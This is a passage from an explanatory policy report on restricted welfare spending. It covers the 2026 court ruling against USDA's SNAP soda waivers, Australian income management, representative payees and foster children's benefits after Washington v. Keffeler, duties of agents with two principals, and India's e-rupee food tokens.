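| Nathan Fleming | Nebraska | Fleming has chronic insomnia and is allergic to coffee and tea, so a dietician recommended energy drinks with little or no sugar |
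| Amanda Johnson | Tennessee | Her daughter has an eating disorder and eats only a few foods, of which the ban would leave two |
| Hunter Starks | West Virginia | Starks works, studies and raises a child alone, and drinks soda in the afternoon for energy |

Johnson, one of the plaintiffs, manages her 19-year-old daughter's affairs as her conservator. The daughter would need a feeding tube without her safe foods.

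USDA's approvals did not let households opt out of a ban for medical or any other reasons, though households could decline to answer the surveys that states planned for evaluating the bans.

USDA first argued that the five could not sue because they had suffered no injury, since they could still buy the products with other money. The court rejected this argument, which relies on the economists' point that money is interchangeable. All five lived below the poverty line, and restricted items that had cost them nothing now cost them full price. Fleming had been taking money from a petrol budget to buy energy drinks. Starks claimed no medical condition, so recipients probably don't need one to bring such a case.

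USDA also argued that SNAP is meant to cover only 70% of a household's food budget, but its lawyer could not explain where that figure came from. The court traced it to the benefit formula, which subtracts 30% of a household's income from the cost of a basic food plan, so the share of the cost that SNAP covers varies with income. For one person, the plan currently costs $306 a month, which is also the maximum benefit. Someone with $200 of counted income receives $246, or about 80% of the cost. Someone with no income receives the full $306 and probably has no other money for soda. The lawyer conceded that some of the country's neediest people rely on SNAP alone.

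### Who may redefine food

Federal law defines food for SNAP as any food for home consumption except alcohol, tobacco and hot ready-to-eat food. USDA had set this definition aside under the law's pilot-project section, which lets it waive "any requirement" for trials that might make SNAP more efficient and improve the delivery of benefits. Such trials may aim to improve administration, make recipients more self-sufficient, test welfare reform strategies, or bring SNAP into line with other programmes. USDA argued that SNAP would be more efficient if it achieved better nutrition for the same money.

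The court read "efficiency" more narrowly, to mean running the programme with less cost and paperwork. It relied heavily on a second section, in which Congress dealt directly with diet and obesity. That section sets stricter criteria for projects and gives USDA no power to waive the definition of food. It lists methods such as larger benefits, incentives to buy fruit and vegetables, and rules requiring shops to stock healthier food. When a general provision and a specific one cover the same subject, courts usually apply the specific one, so USDA could not use the general section to avoid the limits in the second.

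This reading is convincing, but USDA could argue on appeal that the general section allows a soda ban, because it mentions welfare reform and requires every project to be consistent with SNAP's goal of raising levels of nutrition. An appeals court could agree, but it would still have to explain why Congress wrote stricter rules for obesity projects if USDA could ignore them.

The court also found that USDA had broken its own regulation, which requires it to publish a notice in the Federal Register at least 30 days before starting a pilot project that is likely to have a significant impact on the public. On 30 December 2025, two days before the first bans began, USDA announced that this rule did not apply because the waivers restricted only "accessory" foods. West Virginia had already told USDA that its ban would affect all 273,981 recipients in the state. The plaintiffs said they would have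 used the notice period to explain their health needs, and the court found no document in which USDA had considered a medical exception.

On 22 June 2026 the court vacated (cancelled) the five approvals and the December announcement. It declined to judge whether the bans were a good idea, and did not decide whether USDA had acted unreasonably in allowing no medical exceptions. But it said USDA would be "prudent" to consider individual medical circumstances if it denied access to any category of food in future.

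Aragon won because USDA lacked the power to approve the ban, and her diabetes mattered mainly for establishing her right to sue. If Congress removed soda from the definition of food, she would need a different argument. Iowa Legislative Services Agency's *United States District Court for the District of Columbia Decision*, a summary for state lawmakers, suggests that USDA might have been able to approve the bans under the stricter section. That seems doubtful, since the court held that the section doesn't allow USDA to waive the definition of food.

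### What the ruling left standing

The plaintiffs had also asked the court to bar USDA permanently from enforcing the waivers. The court refused, because courts usually identify an agency's error and send the matter back to the agency. By 2 July USDA had told Nebraska to remove its restrictions (Kleiber, 2026, *Nebraska told by USDA to remove restrictions on soda, energy drinks*), but the state could still apply again.

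The ruling also left the waivers in 18 other states in place, although USDA had relied on the same section of the law to approve them. The law firm Covington pointed out that the court's reasoning might affect those waivers too. On 18 November, SNAP recipients sued over all of these waivers, according to *USDA hit with new lawsuit over SNAP benefit junk restrictions* (Higham, 2026). *Class Action Lawsuit Targets Trump Admin's Unlawful SNAP Waiver Restrictions Nationwide* (NCLEJ, 2026) describes the case as a class action, which a few people bring on behalf of everyone in the same position.

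| States | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nebraska | USDA has approved a new waiver, to start on 1 January 2027 |
| Iowa, Tennessee and West Virginia | New requests are with USDA |
| Colorado | The state sent USDA a new request on 20 November |
| The 18 other states | Existing approvals stand while the class action continues |

The first case is on appeal. On 1 December the plaintiffs asked the court to block new waivers in the five states until the appeal ends, according to NCLEJ's *SNAP Advocates Seek to Prevent Re-Approval of Unlawful SNAP Food Restriction Waivers* (2026). Their lawyer, Jeffrey Shinder, argues that the states are relying on the same statutory authority the court has already rejected.

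Nebraska's new waiver seems to fix the notice problem. Sanders (2026) reports in *SNAP Food Waiver Facing Legal Challenge In 5 States* that USDA received 58 comments, most of them opposed, and published its decision in the Federal Register on 30 November. The January start date, a month later than the one on USDA's November list, leaves just over the required 30 days. But USDA decided that none of the comments was "significant" and went ahead. A right to comment helps Fleming only if USDA has to take the comments seriously. The new waiver covers energy drinks again, so unless it makes an exception for cases like his, Fleming will face the same restriction as before.

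Colorado has changed its rule more. *Colorado Submits Waiver to Exclude Sugary Drinks from SNAP Benefits* (Wilson, 2026) describes a new five-year plan that would exclude drinks with at least 5 grams of sweetener per 12 ounces. The plan exempts natural juice, drinks made mainly of milk, meal replacements and "beverages for medical use". Aragon could then buy boxes of natural juice, but not an ordinary can of soda when she needs one to treat low blood sugar, because the till can't detect that need. To allow that purchase, Colorado would have to exempt people as well as products.

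### Wrong refusals at the till

A lawsuit over a state's list doesn't stop shops from applying the list wrongly. In NCLEJ's *Trump Administration Sued over SNAP Food Restriction Waivers* (2026), Craig says he reads the ingredients of everything he buys in Iowa and still has items refused at the till. Under Iowa's rules, a breakfast bar made with whole grain but no ingredient labelled "flour" counted as candy, while chocolates that listed flour did not.

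The penalties encourage shops to refuse permitted items. Under USDA's plan, a shop that sold a restricted item to an undercover shopper would get a warning the first time and be removed from SNAP the second time, though it could then ask for an administrative review. These checks catch a shop that sells cola on a SNAP card but not one that refuses a permitted juice, so a shopkeeper who is unsure about a product is safer blocking it. Colorado's original plan would have reduced this pressure by treating a shop as compliant if it made a sincere effort, despite isolated mistakes.

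USDA required states to report how many complaints they received from shoppers. Those counts might eventually expose a badly made list of restricted items, but they don't settle a shopper's complaint at the checkout.

Whether benefits cover an item can also depend on how a person shops. A walk-in shop follows the rules of the state it is in, while a warehouse filling online orders follows those of the state that issued the card. The man in Boise could use his benefits to buy cola at a shop in neighbouring Oregon, which has no waiver, but not from an online warehouse there. A shopper who can buy a drink one way but not the other will find it hard to tell whether either result is a mistake.

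### Exemptions from income management

Most people on Australian income management can't challenge it by showing that they manage money well, because that isn't what determines whether they are placed on the scheme. The man in Katherine was placed on it because of his time on JobSeeker. A review could correct an error in those dates, but how well he budgets is irrelevant under the rule.

He could apply for an exemption, but the main grounds are narrow. The table combines official figures for the two versions of the scheme on 6 March 2026. It leaves out categories where officials withheld some numbers because so few people were exempt.

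| Reason for exemption | Indigenous | Non-Indigenous |
|---|---|---|
| Payment below a quarter of the maximum | 678 | 458 |
| Child taking part in an approved activity | 178 | 408 |
| Full-time study, under the older version | 18 | 269 |
| Total | 874 | 1,135 |

Indigenous people make up 81% of participants but received only about 44% of these exemptions. The gap is widest for exemptions based on study or a child's activities, with about seven for every 1,000 Indigenous participants and about 109 for every 1,000 non-Indigenous participants.

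These figures don't prove that officials treat applicants unequally, because they count exemptions granted and don't show whether Indigenous people apply less often or officials refuse them more often. Remote communities may also have fewer courses and approved activities. But a rule that exempts people for doing things that are harder to do in remote places will keep a larger share of remote residents on the scheme, even if officials apply it fairly.

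In 2024 an Australian parliamentary inquiry examined whether compulsory income management was compatible with human rights. Its chapter on the evidence, *Key issues raised*, records complaints that the exemption criteria were too limited and the standard of proof too high. A women's council from the central desert told the committee that people who speak English as a second language found it nearly impossible to use the welfare agency's telephone service without a translator. Since a translator can be hard to find, some people who qualify for an exemption probably never apply.

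Witnesses also questioned whether most participants had the problems the scheme was meant to address. In a University of Queensland study, 87% of respondents reported no problems with alcohol and 91% reported none with gambling. People may understate such problems, but even if the true shares are somewhat lower, most participants have neither. Even with a perfect rent record, the single man in Katherine would fit none of the categories in the table unless he began full-time study or his payment fell sharply.

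The North Australian Aboriginal Justice Agency, a legal service, argued that the Northern Territory scheme falls short of the legal standards for guardianship. The comparison with US payees supports this argument. SSA generally presumes that adults can manage their money and must find otherwise before it intervenes, whereas the Northern Territory scheme restricts people's money first and leaves them to seek an exception.

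The department told the inquiry that the government intended to make the scheme voluntary. At its consultations, just over half of participants wanted to leave and almost as many wanted to stay. The government removed the scheme's expiry dates in 2026, so people who can't get an exemption can no longer count on their restrictions expiring.

### A hearing before the restriction

In Cape York and nearby Doomadgee, in Queensland, the Family Responsibilities Commission instead decides cases one person at a time. Its decision makers are nearly all Indigenous. It acts on behaviour that could harm children's wellbeing, and must offer the person a conference with local commissioners before making an order. It can then agree on an arrangement with the person or, as a last resort, impose one.

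Each order expires after three, six or at most twelve months. Before then, the person can ask for a hearing to change the restricted share, shorten the order or end it. A mother who has sorted out her children's schooling could cite that as a reason to end the restriction early, whereas under the Territory's rule it might not count.

The commission reported that voluntary arrangements had risen from about half the total in 2020–21 to roughly two thirds in 2022–23, which it took as a sign of growing personal responsibility. Some of these volunteers may have agreed because they expected an order if they refused, and the commission told the inquiry that it needed some power to compel people. All of this comes from the commission's own evidence, so it is a better guide to the procedure than to the results.

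Several witnesses who criticised compulsory income management thought this model was much fairer. But Padraic Gibson, a researcher at the Jumbunna Institute, objected that Indigenous commissioners would still be running a system based on the idea that Indigenous people can't manage money. Elise Klein, an academic critic of the scheme, said that two cashless card regions had tried community panels and withdrawn them after conflict and the abuse of private data. Her warning is serious, because a hearing about someone's spending reveals private matters to people who may be that person's neighbours.

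The commission's procedure covered only 49 people in March 2026, while the scheme in the Northern Territory had more than 30,000. By a rough estimate, extending the procedure to all of them would be affordable. If each person had one two-hour hearing a year before three commissioners, the hearings would take about 180,000 hours, or the work of roughly 106 full-time people. At an assumed $150,000 (Australian dollars) each, they would cost about $16 million a year, a third of the $49.5 million annual budget for income management. Travel would add to this, but the total would fall if, as in Cape York, officials held hearings only for people whose behaviour had raised a concern.

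Conditional cash programmes could also hold a hearing before imposing a penalty. In Kenya, families who did not know about the fines could hardly ask for a waiver. If an official had to speak to the family before each deduction, the family would learn about the rule and could tell the official about the missing clinic.

### Contesting a single refusal

Formal appeals mostly concern whether someone should be on a scheme at all. When the dispute is over a single payment, people have to rely on complaints, other money or someone willing to intervene. The Australian inquiry received evidence about a student who had to wait for approval to buy second-hand textbooks and lost them to buyers who could pay at once. In another example from the inquiry, an Aboriginal Elder left her shopping and went elsewhere after being told at the till that her card might not cover an item.

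Larger sums can be just as hard to recover. A social housing provider in the Northern Territory reported that 70 families were at risk of eviction because their rent had not been transferred properly. It had asked its counterparts in other states for help, and then the housing minister. The families' legal service eventually wrote to the welfare agency. A tenant would have had a clearer procedure for challenging her placement on income management than for recovering missing rent.

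Courts are too slow for such disputes. The SNAP case was quick by legal standards, but the plaintiffs waited 103 days for a ruling. Craig needed something to drink for his kidneys on the day the shop refused the purchase. An appeal over a $4 carton of juice would also cost everyone involved more than $4.

One wrong entry in a shop's list blocks that product for every SNAP customer. An AI agent that helped many beneficiaries could make such errors worth complaining about. With each shopper's permission, it could record refused items, notice that 40 people had been refused the same juice, and send the shop and the state a single complaint with the ingredients attached. This is an inference, since none of the cases here involved such an agent, and a state would have to agree to answer. Shoppers would still need a person who could approve a disputed item the same day, particularly when the drink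 is a medical treatment, as it was for Aragon.

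## The law on a payee who answers to both the state and the beneficiary

An appeal can change who holds a beneficiary's money, but whoever holds it has duties to both the beneficiary and the Social Security Administration (SSA). SSA's *§ 404.2035. What are the responsibilities of your representative payee?* lists six duties for Social Security benefits, and SSI has a matching regulation. The table applies these duties to the woman on SSI and her sister, who is her payee.

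| Duty | Whom it mainly protects | What the sister has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Use the money only for the beneficiary, in ways the payee judges to be in her best interests | Beneficiary | Pay for rent, electricity and food before anything else |
| Keep the money apart from the payee's own and show who owns it | Beneficiary | Hold it in an account that names the beneficiary as owner |
| Treat interest as the beneficiary's property | Beneficiary | Leave the interest in that account |
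| Report any change that affects the benefit | SSA | Report a new job or a move |
| Account for the money when SSA asks | SSA | Keep receipts and bank statements |
| Report changes in the payee's own life that affect the role | SSA | Tell SSA if she becomes too ill to manage the money |

The sister has wide discretion over spending and may decide that a winter coat matters more than a new kettle, but she has no discretion over whether to report information such as a job to SSA.

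The Social Security Administration's *§ 404.2040. Use of benefit payments* requires a payee to cover the beneficiary's food, shelter, clothing, medical care and personal comfort items first. A payee who has met those needs may support the beneficiary's legal dependants, and may pay debts from before the payee arrangement began if the beneficiary won't need the money in the near future. The payee must save whatever is left.

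In one SSA example, which uses 1980s prices, a man lives in an institution that charges $700 a month. His brother, who is his payee, normally sets aside $25 of the $320 benefit for the man's personal needs and pays the institution the rest. One month the brother spends $35 on shoes, a film and canteen money, so the institution gets $10 less than usual. SSA considers this proper, even though most of the institution's bill remains unpaid.

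### When the beneficiary takes a job

Suppose the woman on SSI starts a part-time cleaning job that pays $485 a month before tax. If she has no other income, the first $85 of her monthly wages doesn't count, and each further dollar reduces her benefit by 50 cents, so her benefit should drop by $200. She asks her sister to say nothing until she knows whether the job will last.

| Each month | No job | Job reported | Job not reported |
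|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | $0 | $485 | $485 |
| SSI | $994 | $794 | $994 |
| Total | $994 | $1,279 | $1,479 |
| Owed to SSA after six months | $0 | $0 | $1,200 |

The sister must report the job. If she didn't, the woman would receive an extra $200 a month, but SSA could later recover it, probably by reducing her payments after she had spent the money. Reporting is therefore usually better for the beneficiary in the long run too. The conflict is greater for someone on Social Security disability benefits, who can lose the whole payment if she keeps earning above a set limit after a trial period.

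The job also leaves the sister managing only 62% of the woman's income, because a payee controls only the SSA benefit and the woman can spend her $485 in wages as she likes. A beneficiary who expects her payee to report a job has a reason to hide it, and the payee can't report a job she doesn't know about. It would help if the sister explained this duty before there was any job to report.

### Creditors, fees and site visits

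The Social Security Administration's *§ 404.2022. Who may not serve as a representative payee?* generally bars creditors, which it defines as people who provide the beneficiary with goods or services for payment. For example, it is meant to keep a landlord who is also a payee from having to choose between collecting his rent and buying the beneficiary a coat.

The rule against creditors serving as payees has wide exceptions, including relatives who live with the beneficiary, legal guardians and licensed care homes. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) also exempts a creditor who poses no risk to the beneficiary and has no substantial conflict of interest. SSA often has no better candidate than a creditor, particularly for someone who lives in a care home and has lost touch with her family. But in the National Research Council's audit, people running group homes misused money far more often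 than court-appointed payees did, so creditors who house the beneficiary deserve more checking than most.

Fees create a smaller conflict because the law caps them. In 2003 an organisation with permission to charge could take 10% of the monthly benefit or $25, whichever was less. The dollar limit has since risen with the cost of living.

State disability-rights organisations visit payees to check for unmet needs, missing money and poorly kept savings, according to the Social Security Administration's (SSA's) *Representative Payee Site Reviews conducted by Protection and Advocacy System*. Under a 2018 Act of Congress, SSA can also ask them to visit a payee after a complaint. Such a visit could expose a care home that kept a resident's pocket money. But it would probably find nothing wrong with a payee that spent every dollar, with full records, on a bill it would otherwise have had to pay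 itself, as many state foster care agencies do.

### Foster children and the Keffeler decision

About 27,000 foster children, or roughly one in 20, receive SSI or Social Security in a given year. They qualify because of their own disability or because a parent has died, retired or become disabled. *Children in Foster Care and Social Security Administration Benefits* (Stoltzfus, Davies and Morton, 2021) reports that the state child welfare agency is payee for more than 80% of these children. In 2018, agencies in 38 states and the District of Columbia had about $179 million of the children's benefits available to offset the cost of care.

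Washington State was one of the states that did this. In 1999 it was payee for 1,411 foster children. It paid foster carers a fixed rate, then repaid itself each month from the child's account, which usually emptied it. Staff sometimes made exceptions for things like orthodontics, computers or holiday presents. The children sued, and the state's highest court ruled for them, reasoning that the agency was acting like a creditor.

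In *Washington v. Keffeler* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling. The Social Security Act protects benefits from "execution, levy, attachment, garnishment, or other legal process", which are ways for a creditor to seize money through a court or similar body. Washington had not seized the money, because SSA had already given it the money as payee, and payees may spend benefits on food and shelter.

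The Court also held that the state was not a creditor, because no law required foster children to repay the cost of their care. This helped the state win, but it is also the children's best argument. If they owed nothing, the payments did not clear a debt, and they would have received the same care without paying.

Suppose a 14-year-old girl receives $1,100 a month in benefits because her father has died, and her foster care costs the state $1,500 a month. The table compares the state as payee with an aunt who saves the benefits for her.

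| | State as payee | Aunt as payee |
|---|---|---|
| Foster carer receives each month | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| State pays from its own budget | $400 | $1,500 |
| Girl's savings by her 18th birthday | $0 | $52,800 |

The state could not force the aunt to hand over the benefit. The girl's savings therefore depend on whom SSA appoints as payee, although her care is the same either way.

### What each side argues

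The states' defenders say that a child's benefit is for current needs and that an agency spending it on food and housing does what a parent would do. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted SSA's view that a payee serves a child by meeting basic needs and does not have to build up a trust fund from overlapping state and federal money. It also warned that the children's reasoning would stop parents from spending a child's benefit on the child, because parents already have to support their children.

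The comparison with parents is weaker than it looks because a parent's own money usually pays for the whole household. A benefit that covers the child's food can leave more for everyone, including the child, whereas a state's savings go into a public budget. Stoltzfus and colleagues also report advocates' argument that states don't ask foster children with other assets or income to repay the cost of their care.

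The states have a better argument in SSI's $2,000 savings limit, which a disabled foster child who saved $994 a month would pass in the third month. This was a serious objection in 2003, but Congress has since created ABLE accounts, which let people with disabilities save up to $100,000 without losing SSI. The limit never applied to survivor benefits, which Social Security pays regardless of the child's savings.

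The Court also worried that states would stop finding eligible children if they couldn't keep the money. Washington said that screening children for SSI and applying for them took 27 staff and $1.9 million a year. That was about $1,900 for each foster child who received SSI, and the fee could cover at most $300 of it. But reimbursement has not produced thorough screening. One study estimated that more than 20% of children in out-of-home care had conditions severe enough for SSI, while only 5.3% of foster children received either SSI or Social Security. Part of the gap exists because federal foster care payments can cancel out SSI, so some of these children would gain nothing by applying.

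The children's case seems stronger for survivor benefits than for SSI. A dead parent earned the survivor benefit through payroll taxes, and the child can save it without penalty. SSI is a means-tested payment for basic needs, which foster care already covers. However, a disabled child leaving care may need savings more than other children do.

### What Keffeler left open

The Court decided only whether reimbursement was a forbidden seizure of benefits. It did not rule on the children's claim that Washington had broken its duties as payee by emptying their accounts automatically, without using judgment about each child.

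A 2007 North Carolina case shows why that claim matters. A boy had inherited a house with a mortgage from his adoptive father. The county agency, as his payee, spent his Social Security on foster care and let the mortgage go unpaid until the lender began foreclosure. A court ordered the agency to use part of the benefit for the mortgage and repairs, because otherwise the boy would be homeless when he left care. An appeals court upheld the order. The agency had spent the money on permitted items, but it had ignored the boy's coming need for a home.

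Courts have disagreed about whether a state must notify a child when it applies to become the child's payee. In 2004 Washington's highest court held that SSA's ordinary notice was enough. In 2013 a Maryland appeals court held that the state must tell the child's legal representative when it applies to be payee and when it receives the money. SSA sends its notice to the child's guardian, who may be the same agency that is applying to be payee.

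Keffeler's reasoning about the child's interests also relied on Chevron deference, under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024 but let its earlier decisions stand. Keffeler is therefore still the law, but SSA would have less of an advantage in a new case about a payee's duties.

### State changes since 2025

Most of the change has come from politics. In December 2025 the Administration for Children and Families' *ACF Notifies 39 Governors* announced letters asking states to stop taking survivor benefits. Only 11 states had stopped by then. The federal count of states that had stopped was 30 by 15 July 2026, and HHS (2026), the US health department, had raised it to 41 by November. The other nine are Connecticut, Florida, Illinois, Maryland, Minnesota, New York, Pennsylvania, Texas and Wisconsin, according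 to The Baltimore Focal's *Federal Officials Press Maryland to End 'Orphan Tax'* (2026).

The count of 41 includes states that have only promised to stop or have stopped only in part. South Carolina's change depends on extra funding and can't begin before July 2027, according to the SC Daily Gazette's *SC uses orphaned children's benefits to pay for their care* (2026). Michigan has saved part of the money for foster children since 1 October 2026, and advocates there want it to save the rest. Maryland is on the list of nine, but it already requires the agency to save 40% of a child's benefits at ages 14 and 15 and 80% at 16 and 17. Under that rule, the girl in the example would leave care at 18 with $31,680.

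Replacing the money appears affordable. HHS estimates that survivor benefits make up 0.22% of state child welfare budgets. South Carolina needs $1.6 million a year to stop using the benefits of 301 children.

The sums matter far more to the children. Justin Kasieta was 13 when his father died. Michigan took about $18,000 of his survivor benefits over his three years in foster care, and he learned this only after pressing his caseworker for months (Mencarini, 2026, *Michigan under pressure to end 'orphan tax' on benefits for foster youth*).

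The federal campaign concerns survivor benefits, so a state can do what HHS asks and keep using disabled children's SSI. That would leave out many children. In Washington in 1999, 1,011 of the 1,480 foster children on benefits received SSI.

### What the law asks of an agent with two principals

In law, an agent is someone who acts for another person, called the principal. An agent generally may not also act for someone on the other side of the same deal unless the principal consents. The American Law Institute's third Restatement of Agency (2006), a summary of case law that US courts often follow, requires the agent seeking consent to act in good faith, deal fairly, and disclose the facts that would reasonably affect the principal's decision. The consent must cover a particular transaction, or a type of transaction that the principal could expect, so a vague waiver of all conflicts is not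 enough.

Suppose one estate agent acts for both the seller and the buyer of a house. The seller would accept $190,000, and the buyer would pay $210,000. The agent must tell each of them that he also acts for the other, and he owes them both good faith and fair dealing. If he also told each one the other's limit, neither could bargain, so they usually agree that he will keep the limits to himself. He can then carry offers and arrange inspections, but he can't push for a better price for either side. Both give up an advocate in return for a cheaper or faster sale, which is reasonable only if they understood the arrangement.

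Trust law is stricter about a trustee's outside interests, and it deals more often with beneficiaries whose interests conflict. A trustee must act solely for the beneficiaries. If the trustee has a personal stake in a decision, the trust's terms, a court or the beneficiaries must approve it. Where a trust has several beneficiaries, the trustee must be impartial, giving proper weight to each person's interests under the trust's terms. For example, if a widow receives the income and her children will inherit the capital, buying only high-yield bonds would favour the widow, while buying only fast-growing shares that pay no dividends would favour the children.

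The American Bar Association's model rules for lawyers cover payment by a third party, whose position is closer to that of a state funding a benefit. A lawyer may take a fee from someone other than the client only if the client gives informed consent, the payer does not interfere with the lawyer's judgment, and the client's information stays confidential. A lawyer must withdraw if continuing would break the rules, and must take reasonable steps to protect the client when withdrawing. A trustee who resigns must likewise look after the property until a successor takes over.

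### Why payees fit these rules badly

A payee arrangement usually begins without the beneficiary's consent, and some adults object to it. SSA must find that the appointment serves the beneficiary's interest, and she can appeal the choice, but neither the finding nor the right to appeal amounts to consent.

Naming a preferred payee in advance comes closest to consent. It shows whom the beneficiary trusted, but not whether she accepted a particular conflict of interest. A woman who named her sister five years ago may never have thought about who would report her wages.

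Disclosure is easier to achieve. Even if the woman can't manage the money herself, the sister can explain the reporting duty and show her the bank statements. A state agency could tell a 15-year-old, and the lawyer or other adult who represents him in court, how much it receives and where the money goes. Kasieta should not have had to press his caseworker for that information.

The sister shouldn't be impartial between the woman and SSA when she spends the benefit. SSA funds it but has no claim on the money once it has paid the correct amount, so she shouldn't weigh the woman's need for a coat against the government's wish to save. Her duties to SSA are to give it accurate information and to account for the money. This makes her closer to a trustee with a strict supervisor than to the estate agent with two clients. Her loyalties do conflict when she has to report the job, but the conflict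 is narrow.

A state foster care agency has a wider conflict of interest, because its budget gains whenever it spends the child's benefit on care. Neither a young child's consent nor a notice the agency sends to itself can solve this. The states that now save survivor benefits take a simpler approach. They remove the agency's financial interest but keep the agency as payee when no relative is suitable.

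Withdrawing is the usual answer to an unmanageable conflict, but it can hurt the beneficiary. If a payee is no longer willing to serve, SSA stops sending that payee the money and pays another payee or the beneficiary directly. It may suspend payments if direct payment would cause the beneficiary substantial harm and it can't find a suitable replacement before the next payment is due. The woman's $560 rent would still be due during a suspension. If her sister wanted to stop serving as payee, the sister should warn SSA early, suggest a replacement and pay the next month's rent from any money she holds. She would then return the remaining savings to SSA for the next payee.

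## Tests of AI agents and of software that enforces spending rules

A payee can decide that a winter coat matters more than a kettle, but software that enforces a fixed rule can't. Governments already use such software on benefit money. India, for example, has programmed payments so that they can be spent only on food, and Australia used an automated system to cancel job seekers' payments. Neither system is an AI agent, but both have been used on real people's benefits, whereas tests of AI agents so far have used application forms and invented scenarios.

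### India's food-only money

India provides free grain to more than 800 million people, mostly through licensed ration shops. In February 2026 the government began giving some of them tokens in e-rupees instead. The e-rupee is a digital currency that the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank, launched in late 2022.

Fintech News Singapore's *India pilots welfare distribution via e-rupee to boost CBDC adoption* relays a Reuters report that the RBI also hoped welfare payments would get more people using the e-rupee. E-rupee transactions had totaled only about $3.6 billion since the currency's launch, while India's main instant-payment system handles more than $300 billion a month.

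Each household receives its monthly entitlement as a token in a digital wallet. At the shop, the customer scans a QR code, or gives a coupon code if she has only a basic phone, and the money goes straight to the shopkeeper. Officials quoted in Rediff's *Government To Expand Digital Food Subsidy Programme* (2026) describe the token as a sort of digital coupon that rejects purchases outside the approved category. People without a phone can still collect grain the old way. Gujarat also has machines that dispense grain around the clock in return for a QR code or a texted password, according to Central Banking's *India launches CBDC pilot using 24/7 grain ATMs*.

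The token solves some problems. Ration shops used to identify people by fingerprint or other biometric checks, which sometimes failed, and people who came late in the month often found that the shop had run out. A mother whose shop has no rice can now take her token to another approved outlet. But the token expires after a month, and if no outlet has rice by then, she loses that month's food unless officials extend the token. They have ruled out extensions beyond three months.

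Officials expect the tokens to cut the cost of the subsidy by 4% to 5%. Some of that could come from less fraud and some from tokens that expire before anyone uses them. Both would appear in the accounts as the same saving, so the government should report expired tokens separately.

The scheme changed different things in different places. Vikaspedia, a government information site, describes the first two launches, and ThePrint's *CBDC-based DBT launched for PMGKAY beneficiaries in Chandigarh, Dadra & Nagar Haveli* (2026) describes the third. The column on earlier arrangements draws on a ministry's 2025 answer to the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of parliament.

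| Place | Start in 2026 | What people received before | What the token buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, four districts | 15 February | Grain | The grain they are entitled to |
| Puducherry | 26 February | Cash | The grain they are entitled to |
| Chandigarh, and Dadra and Nagar Haveli | 14 August | Cash, though only in urban areas of Dadra and Nagar Haveli | Grain, pulses and other essential foods from approved merchants |

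In Gujarat the token gives people a little more choice than a sack of grain did. In Chandigarh it is a new restriction, because Chandigarh had paid the subsidy into bank accounts since 2015 and people could spend that money on anything. Officials there nevertheless said that people would have more choice, because they could buy pulses as well as wheat and rice.

In the Mexican experiment mentioned earlier, households given cash ate as well as those given food. Officials justify the restriction by saying that people might spend cash on other things, which is possible.

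The e-rupee can also widen people's options. In a pilot in Maharashtra, the state puts 80% of the cost of farm equipment into a farmer's wallet, which the farmer can spend only with approved sellers. A farmer buying equipment for 10,000 rupees pays 2,000 at the start, instead of paying the full price and waiting weeks or months for a refund. An official there said sellers often refuse credit to farmers of lower social standing, so a restricted payment up front could be worth more to those farmers than a later refund in cash.

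### Failures and complaints

By late April 2026 about 15,000 people in Gujarat had enrolled. The state aimed to cover all 7.5 million eligible families by June but fell far short. Ration shopkeepers in the Rajkot district say that only about 600,000 of 7.2 million ration cards (8%) were linked to the system in November, according to a Gujarati report by Akila News on 4 December.

The shopkeepers had petitioned the district supply officer to fix the system. They said that the bank's merchant portal did not work, that they argued with customers every day, and that the state was telling them to bill enrolled households only in e-rupees. If so, only households that have not enrolled can still collect grain the old way. An enrolled family whose payment fails may be worse off than a neighbour who never enrolled.

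The petitioners have other demands pending, and a digital record of every sale makes it harder for a dishonest shopkeeper to divert grain. Both are reasons to be cautious about the complaint. But shopkeepers used to wait for their money, and the system now pays them as soon as they make a sale. They have a reason to want it to work, which makes their complaint about the portal more believable.

Enrolment may also become hard to avoid. A November report in Hindi by Nai Dunia warns cardholders in Bhopal, where a pilot is about to start, that their grain could be held up unless they verify their identity digitally.

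Policy Circle's *Can digital food currency address PDS design flaws*, a commentary on the Gujarat pilot, argues that the scheme's failure rate will matter more than its novelty. Neither the officials nor the shopkeepers give such a rate. If payments failed for 1% of households each month, 6,000 households would be affected at November's enrolment and 72,000 if every card in Gujarat were linked. The commentary also discusses who would be responsible for a failure. A family with a failed coupon could go to the food department, the bank, the wallet provider or the shopkeeper, and each could blame another. The commentary recommends deadlines for settling complaints and compensation for people wrongly refused.

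Governance Now's *DBT Chandigarh* reports that researchers surveyed 200 people in Chandigarh in December 2015, after cash payments had replaced grain there. Three months after the change, close to 40% had not received a payment. One woman held a passbook from one bank, but an official explained that her money had gone to an account at another. The government's records would have shown that it had paid her.

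The government did not wait for results like these before expanding the e-rupee scheme. According to Central Banking's *India extends programmable CBDC welfare scheme*, the government called the Chandigarh launch a "proof of concept for the nation" the day before it took place. Eight days after the launch, Amar Ujala's *घर-घर पहुंचेगी डिजिटल मुद्रा* (2026) reported a plan to extend the scheme to seven states, including Uttar Pradesh, based on successful trials in Gujarat, Chandigarh, and Dadra and Nagar Haveli. Gujarat's trial had run for six months by then, but the other two had not completed a monthly ration cycle, so nobody could yet have known how many of their tokens would expire unspent.

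At the August launch, the food minister, Pralhad Joshi, promised that the system would not exclude any eligible person and that "wrongful beneficiaries will be automatically deleted". Both promises can hold only if the software never classifies an eligible person as ineligible.

### Automated penalties in Australia

Australia has promised compensation to people who lost benefits under a partly automated system. People on unemployment payments must meet "mutual obligations", such as attending appointments and looking for work. Under the Targeted Compliance Framework, someone who does not meet them can have a payment reduced or cancelled.

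Some of those cancellations were unlawful. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) set out its response in *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (December 2025). The response followed reports by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, and reviews that found the system needed more safeguards to make sure that decisions involved proper discretion. DEWR promised to remove automated decisions wherever the law required a person to decide, and to fix known faults that had affected some cancellations.

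If the man in Katherine misses an appointment in the week his landlord evicts him, the system's record is accurate, but it doesn't settle whether he should lose his payment. Under the new process, a person must first consider his circumstances, including the risk of homelessness, any family violence and anything else that makes the obligations hard to meet. Income management restricts only half of his payment, but a cancellation takes all of it, so a mistaken cancellation does much more harm.

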